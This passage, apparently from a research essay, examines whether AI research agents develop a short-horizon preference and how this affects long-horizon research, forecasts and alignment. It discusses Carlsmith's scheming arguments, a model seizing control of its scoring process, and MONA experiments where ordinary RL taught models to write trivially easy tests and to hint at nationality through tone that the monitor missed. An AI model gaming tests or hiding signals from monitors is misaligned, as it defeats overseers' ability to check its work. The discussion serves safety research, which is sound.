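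Longer episodes don't directly reward goals that extend beyond the episode. If an episode lasts a month, the reward depends on what happens in that month, so a model that sacrifices some of it for the distant future gets a lower score, just as it would in a five-minute episode. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that long episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because they give a model practice at reasoning about and predicting distant consequences, and a long-term goal could build on that. Carlsmith also has a vaguer intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but doesn't know how to justify it.

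A more concrete risk is that a longer episode gives a model more room to misbehave, even if it pursues only reward within that episode. In a month-long episode, it could join an effort to seize control of the scoring process and benefit before the episode ends, which it would have little time to do in an hour.

Keeping episodes short and having a judge estimate long-run value doesn't remove the risk of scheming. If this works, Carlsmith points out, the model learns to care about results beyond its episode, which the developer intended but scheming also requires. The judge's estimates are also less precise than actual results. The judge might recognize that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years but miss the harm to others, so training could instil a goal that nobody meant to reward. If the method fails, the model learns to please the judge instead.

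No experiment supports or refutes these arguments, and their strength depends on what kind of patience research requires. An agent that waits three days for a loss curve needs to care about a result that arrives before the project ends. That seems a modest extension of what agents already do, and well short of the month-long episodes Carlsmith has in mind. But some ideas prove valuable only through other people's later work, after the project is over. Training an agent to pursue such ideas for their own sake would mean deliberately giving it a beyond-episode goal.

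### Approval in place of outcomes

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind, might separate long-horizon judgement from long-horizon reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent agents from learning multi-step schemes that no human would notice.

In ordinary RL, an agent's action at step i gets credit for every reward that follows it:

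rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

In MONA it gets credit only for

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only steps whose usefulness the overseer can see. It gains nothing in training from preparing the ground for a trick, because rewards from later steps never reach the earlier ones.

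The experiments compare ordinary RL with MONA, using the same rewards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program, and part of its reward depended on the program passing those tests. Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on proper tests that the model hadn't seen. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the right answer, and the model learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary under ordinary RL but not under MONA. The monitor didn't catch these hints.

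Applied to research, MONA would change the timing of the reward. If an agent proposes a three-day run, the overseer estimates the run's value from the proposal and rewards the agent within minutes, as soon as it would for a ten-minute run. The time limit no longer penalizes long runs, and the developer doesn't have to carry out most of the experiments, so most of the cost in the table of episode lengths disappears. "Myopic" here refers to steps, not hours, so an agent trained this way could be willing to wait for a long run.

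MONA could counteract a short-horizon preference, but only as far as the overseer's judgement allows. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They think MONA would have had great difficulty producing a famous 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo, which expert players first took for a blunder. Similarly, an overseer would mark down a slow research idea that looks wrong to every expert until the results come in. If the overseer is a model with its own short-horizon preference, the agent will learn that preference too.

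Farquhar and colleagues' most important finding for this purpose is that approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good, because an overseer that checks how the plan turned out gives the agent the same incentives as ordinary RL. In the loan task, when they based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, the model went back to hinting at nationality. They describe a range of options, from an overseer who asks what they would do next themselves, through prediction markets, to an overseer who waits for the final result. Further along that range, the agent can learn more surprising ideas but less protection remains. Where to stop is an open question. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces one of the original experiments, a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera, and adds several forms of learned approval to start mapping the range.

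The two versions of Meta's predictor differ in how close they are to MONA. The one that only reads plans and code could serve as a MONA overseer with little change. The one that runs pilots looks at what a proposal does in practice, so an agent trained on its approval would have a reason to propose ideas that do well for five minutes. Faraday's judge is even further from MONA, because it assigns credit to each turn after seeing how the whole attempt turned out.

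An overseer can still be well informed. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to draw on slow, expensive work, including whole research projects, as long as the approval doesn't use the outcome of the agent's own actions. An overseer could presumably study thousands of other people's completed training runs, including those that looked bad at first and ended well, to learn when a slow start is a bad sign.

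An agent trained with MONA earns its reward from its proposals, so it can still learn to oversell them. A three-day run is easier to oversell than a ten-minute run whose result is about to arrive. A developer could check for this by running a small random sample of approved proposals and comparing the results with the overseer's estimates. The developer would have to use the results only to audit the overseer, because rewarding the agent for them would remove MONA's protection. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, and they tested it only on two-step language tasks and the grid world. Researchers could already use completed experiments, without any RL, to measure whether an overseer can judge a three-day experiment from its description well enough for its judgments to be used in training.

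## What a lasting preference would mean for long-horizon research

If research agents do have a lasting short-horizon preference, the harm to a field would depend mainly on how much it needs slow experiments and on whether people make up for what the agents leave out.

A shortage of compute also leads to short experiments, but more compute fixes that. In the earlier example, an agent that runs sweeps only because it has 8 hours would switch to long runs if it had 100 hours, and would gain 15.7 points on average. An agent with a strong short-horizon preference would fill the extra time with more sweeps and gain 6.0 points, so a developer who bought more chips to get more ambitious research would not get it.

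### The cost of a lopsided split

A small model shows how the cost depends on the kind of research. An agent gives a share s of its effort to quick work and the rest to slow-to-check ideas. Both have diminishing returns, so four times the effort brings twice the output. If the two contribute separately,

output = √s + √(1 − s).

If neither is worth anything without the other,

output = √(s(1 − s)).

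An even split is best in both cases. The table shows how much a lopsided split loses and how much compute an agent would need to match the even split while keeping its lopsided one.

| Quick work / slow work | Loss if the two add up | Compute needed to catch up | Loss if progress needs both | Compute needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 11% | 1.25 times | 40% | 1.7 times |
| 99 / 1 | 23% | 1.7 times | 80% | 5 times |
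| 100 / 0 | 29% | 2 times | 100% | No amount is enough |

The percentage losses are the same for any budget, because the agent divides a larger budget in the same proportions. If the contributions of short-horizon and long-horizon work add together, the preference is an inefficiency that a rich developer could offset by spending more, but if progress needs both kinds of work, the preference can hold back a whole field.

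The assumption that an even split is best matters a great deal. If quick work is three times as productive, and output is 3√s + √(1 − s), the best split is 90% quick work and 10% slow work. An agent that spends 99% of its effort on quick work then loses only about 2% of the best possible output, while an agent that divides its effort evenly loses 11%. Someone who sees agents spend 90% of their compute on quick runs can't tell whether this is a mistake without knowing what the slow runs would have been worth.

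### Where progress needs slow work

In pretraining, the evidence suggests that progress needs both short and long experiments. A result from a small run is only a guess about large models until somebody trains a large model with it. For example, the Muon optimiser came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, and Cunningham and Shetty report that the developers of Kimi K2 (a trillion parameters) and GLM-4.5 (355 billion) later adopted it. Half-hour runs were enough to find Muon, but it took far larger ones to show that it worked at that size. Agents that ran only short experiments would produce many candidates that nobody had tested at scale.

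Pretraining is also where it would be hardest to tell whether an agent chose small runs out of preference or for lack of compute. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast of which areas of AI research will speed up first, scores ten areas from 1 to 10 on several factors. The scores combine one person's judgement with ratings from three AI systems, so they are informed guesses. Pretraining gets 7.5 for feedback quality but only 2.1 for how much extra labour would help without extra compute. Its results are clear but take a lot of compute to get, so even an agent with no bias would often have to settle for small runs.

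The evidence on post-training is mixed. In half-hour runs, Anthropic's alignment agents found methods that carried over to larger models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also describes a harder test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, against 72% for the released version. Quick experiments achieved a lot in that test, which fits the case where the contributions of quick and long work add up. But half-hour runs could not replace long ones if harder failures appear only when an agent works for days. Chen and colleagues warn that this may be so, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe such failures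 reliably.

A short-horizon preference would probably do the least harm in inference efficiency, which means making a trained model cheaper to run. A faster piece of code is useful by itself, and a program can time it at once. In the forecast, training and inference efficiency scores 9.1 for feedback, the highest of the ten areas. Cunningham and Shetty's examples include AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that sped up a key piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. Some efficiency ideas are still slow, such as a new architecture that is cheap to run but needs a full training run first, but quick work probably deserves most of the effort.

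### Many copies with the same leaning

Human researchers have biases about time too, but their biases differ. If half of a field's researchers put 90% of their effort into quick work and the other half put in 10%, the field as a whole divides its effort evenly. A thousand copies of an agent that puts 90% of its effort into quick work still put 90% of their combined effort there.

More generally, suppose each of n researchers leans towards quick or slow work by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and any two of them have leanings with correlation ρ. The average leaning then has a standard deviation of

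σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If individual researchers' leanings have a standard deviation of σ, the average leaning of 100 independent researchers has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, so their leanings nearly cancel out. With a correlation of 0.9, which might describe copies of one model that differ only in their instructions, it is 0.95σ, and adding more copies hardly reduces it. People aren't independent either, since they share funders, deadlines and journals, but they have different teachers, tastes and stubborn convictions.

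The best evidence on how alike the copies are is about their research ideas rather than their time horizons. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. It compared the more than 90,000 research proposals they wrote with the papers that people published in 2026. One measure is roughly the share of a proposal's content that appears in no similar proposal. Human papers on machine-learning systems scored 85%, while agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when given only the area's name and definition.

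Some of this is easy to fix. When Zhong and colleagues assigned topics and let the agents read one another's proposals, the score rose to 53%, and agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 81% under the same conditions. But the proposals still matched what people went on to do only about 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. Groups up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human level. Assigning topics wouldn't necessarily remove a short-horizon preference either, because fifty agents with fifty topics could each propose a ten-minute experiment.

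Buying agents from several developers may help less than it seems. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the answers converged. They suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus, though shared pretraining text would have a similar effect. However, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes its agents as methodologically diverse, which is some evidence that agents don't think alike on every kind of task.

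Anthropic's alignment agents converged on similar methods but could also abandon them. Of their methods against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach the literature already favoured. On two other failures, jailbreaks and hiding uncertainty, the agents moved from one family of methods to another once it scored better, and they got those scores within an hour. Slow ideas do not produce scores that quickly, so agents that shared a habit of avoiding them would get no evidence that the habit was wrong.

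### What the preference would do to forecasts

Some forecasts of AI progress, such as the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, depend heavily on how fast agents' research taste improves. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which explains this simulation, uses the term "taste-only singularity" for a period in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last because of better research taste, without better coding or more compute. "Singularity" here refers to the accelerating curve, which flattens out once AI approaches the limits of what is possible.

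Whether this happens depends on two opposing forces. Better AI has better taste and so gets more out of each experiment, but ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In simplified form, with compute and coding fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to

S^(m − β),

where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of efficiency and β measures how much harder further progress becomes. If m is larger than β, growth speeds up, and otherwise it slows down.

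Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the simulation. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, compared with 15.7 points before. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the simulation had used about 8 points per doubling. Changing this to 4.6 raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

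Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations and don't offer them as forecasts. One of their assumptions is that the parts of research taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the part it measures. A short-horizon preference would break that assumption, because agents would keep improving at quickly scored work while their judgement about slow work lagged behind.

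The small model of effort gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that progress needs both kinds of work equally, so that overall taste is the square root of taste on quick work times taste on slow work. Taste on quick work doubles every 4.6 points and taste on slow work every d points. Overall taste then doubles every D points, where

1/D = ½ (1/4.6 + 1/d).

If taste on slow work improves at the old rate of 15.7 points per doubling, D is 7.1, only a little faster than Kokotajlo's 8. If it doesn't improve at all, D is 9.2, and the probability of a taste-only singularity should fall below the original 51%. The break-even point is a doubling every 31 points. If the two kinds of work instead simply add up, quick work comes to dominate the total, D approaches 4.6, and the 88% estimate roughly holds.

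Some evidence suggests that agents judge slow questions worse than quick ones. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 points in agents' software and machine learning work where the agent could have taken either of two directions and one turned out better. They showed 14 models the work up to that point and asked them to choose. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible and 21.0% when the evidence appeared only after substantial further work. Giving two of the models more room to reason didn't help. But late evidence makes a question harder for anyone, and a comparison at one moment can't show whether taste is improving more slowly on slow questions than on quick ones.

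Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who ran the shadow evaluations with Kirgis and colleagues, expect the gap to matter. They think progress will be quick where success is easy to verify, as in making AI systems more efficient, but don't expect this to cause explosive progress across the board. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much you gain by speeding up the rest. If half of research goes 100 times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole goes about twice as fast. Amdahl's law treats slow work as even more of a bottleneck than the square-root model does. Kapoor and Narayanan call their findings tentative.

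TasteVal could also understate the speed of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the leading companies may not yet be training for research taste directly, so taste on slow work could improve sharply once they do.

### Research that nobody can score quickly

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is one field where much of the work has no quick score. The forecast that rated pretraining gives five areas of safety research an average of 3.4 for feedback, against 7.5 for five areas of capabilities research. It rates safety higher, at 8.1 against 4.5, on how much extra labour would help without extra compute. If agents neglected safety research, a shortage of compute would therefore be a poor explanation. The cause would probably be a preference for checkable results rather than quick ones.

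Agents with a lasting preference for short-horizon research would focus on failures that already have benchmarks. This is valuable, as the work of Chen and colleagues shows, but it neglects other failures. A developer could end up with a model that does well on everything the agents chose to measure and still have failures they didn't measure.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains why people might not notice a short-horizon preference. The paper focuses on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how to divide effort between research directions. A short-horizon preference would distort that decision. An agent that learned from flawed human ratings would also tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

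When studies share a bias, their combined evidence looks stronger than it is. As an invented example, suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten studies is twice as likely to be reassuring if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results cut the chance that the model is unsafe to about 0.1%. If copies of one agent ran all ten as short tests that share a blind spot, and so would always agree, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the chance that the model is unsafe is still 33%. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about agents with the same weights and training data, without assuming that the agents have any particular preference.

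One view is that alignment research is no worse off than other fields in this respect. Developers training an agent to do medical research can't wait for a clinical trial before each update either, and even in AI capabilities research a rising score may measure the wrong thing. Most fields judge work by whether it is technically sound and whether others build on it, and people can judge alignment papers the same way. Only the last step, whether the work makes a superintelligent system safe, is unusually hard to check. Since nearly every kind of research needs judgement about slow questions, companies also have a commercial reason to train agents in that judgement.

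*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, replies that the difference is whether anyone can safely observe the outcome. A company that trains an agent to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and learn something from each failure. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the training. Capabilities research also has vague questions, such as whether an idea is promising, but the answer eventually shows up in benchmark scores.

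The reply is convincing about the last step but less so about the steps before it. On the last step, Bowkis and colleagues add that a field that can't learn from its failures can't rely on repetition to correct bad judgement. On the earlier steps, Carlsmith says in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much empirical alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that automating it would help a great deal with automating the rest. Conceptual work is harder because people can often evaluate it only by thinking about it. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) also sees conceptual work as the bottleneck, specifically turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. In March 2026, Africa thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement on this within 18 months.

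Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities simply because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. If agents also preferred short-horizon work with easier feedback, the gap would widen, and nobody could tell from the slow progress alone how much the preference had contributed.

### What could limit the damage

An agent's preference affects only the decisions the agent makes, and so far people have usually chosen the problem, the metric and the length of a run. This protection weakens as agents write more of the proposals, because people then choose from a list the agents have already narrowed.

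People also drift towards what they can measure. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics science covered shrank by 4.6%. This narrowing can be explained without any preference in AI agents, and it suggests that human control over the agenda wouldn't fully offset such a preference.

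Short-horizon research can also make long-horizon research cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats inference efficiency as a separate feedback loop. Better models find ways to run models more cheaply, so the same chips can run more agents, including agents that work on making training more efficient. In the paper's model, progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths of this loop and the main one add up to more than 1. If the main loop had a strength of 0.8, an inference loop of 0.3 would be enough. Easily scored work on inference could therefore push the total above 1 even if training research were slow.

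Faster training helps more directly because it shortens the experiments themselves. Karpathy's agent cut training time by about 11%, which would shorten a three-day run to about 64 hours if the gain carried over. Enough such gains would make some slow ideas quick to test, and an agent that prefers quick feedback would no longer avoid them. Researchers may instead use the saved time to train larger models, in which case the experiments would take as long as before.

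A developer who notices the preference can try to train it away. Pan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the reasoning of another model that had seen how each decision turned out. The trained model made better decisions on unseen tasks and completed more software tasks from start to finish. Because copies of a model share their flaws, one round of training can correct all of them, whereas changing the habits of a human field can take a generation. But this training needs examples in which somebody followed a slow research direction to its end, and agents with a short-horizon preference would produce few of those.

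Noticing the preference is the harder part. In pretraining, a developer could use a reserved share of compute to check for it, and would eventually learn of the mistake from a rival's better model anyway. In alignment, the developer might not learn that a neglected question mattered until a model was already in use.
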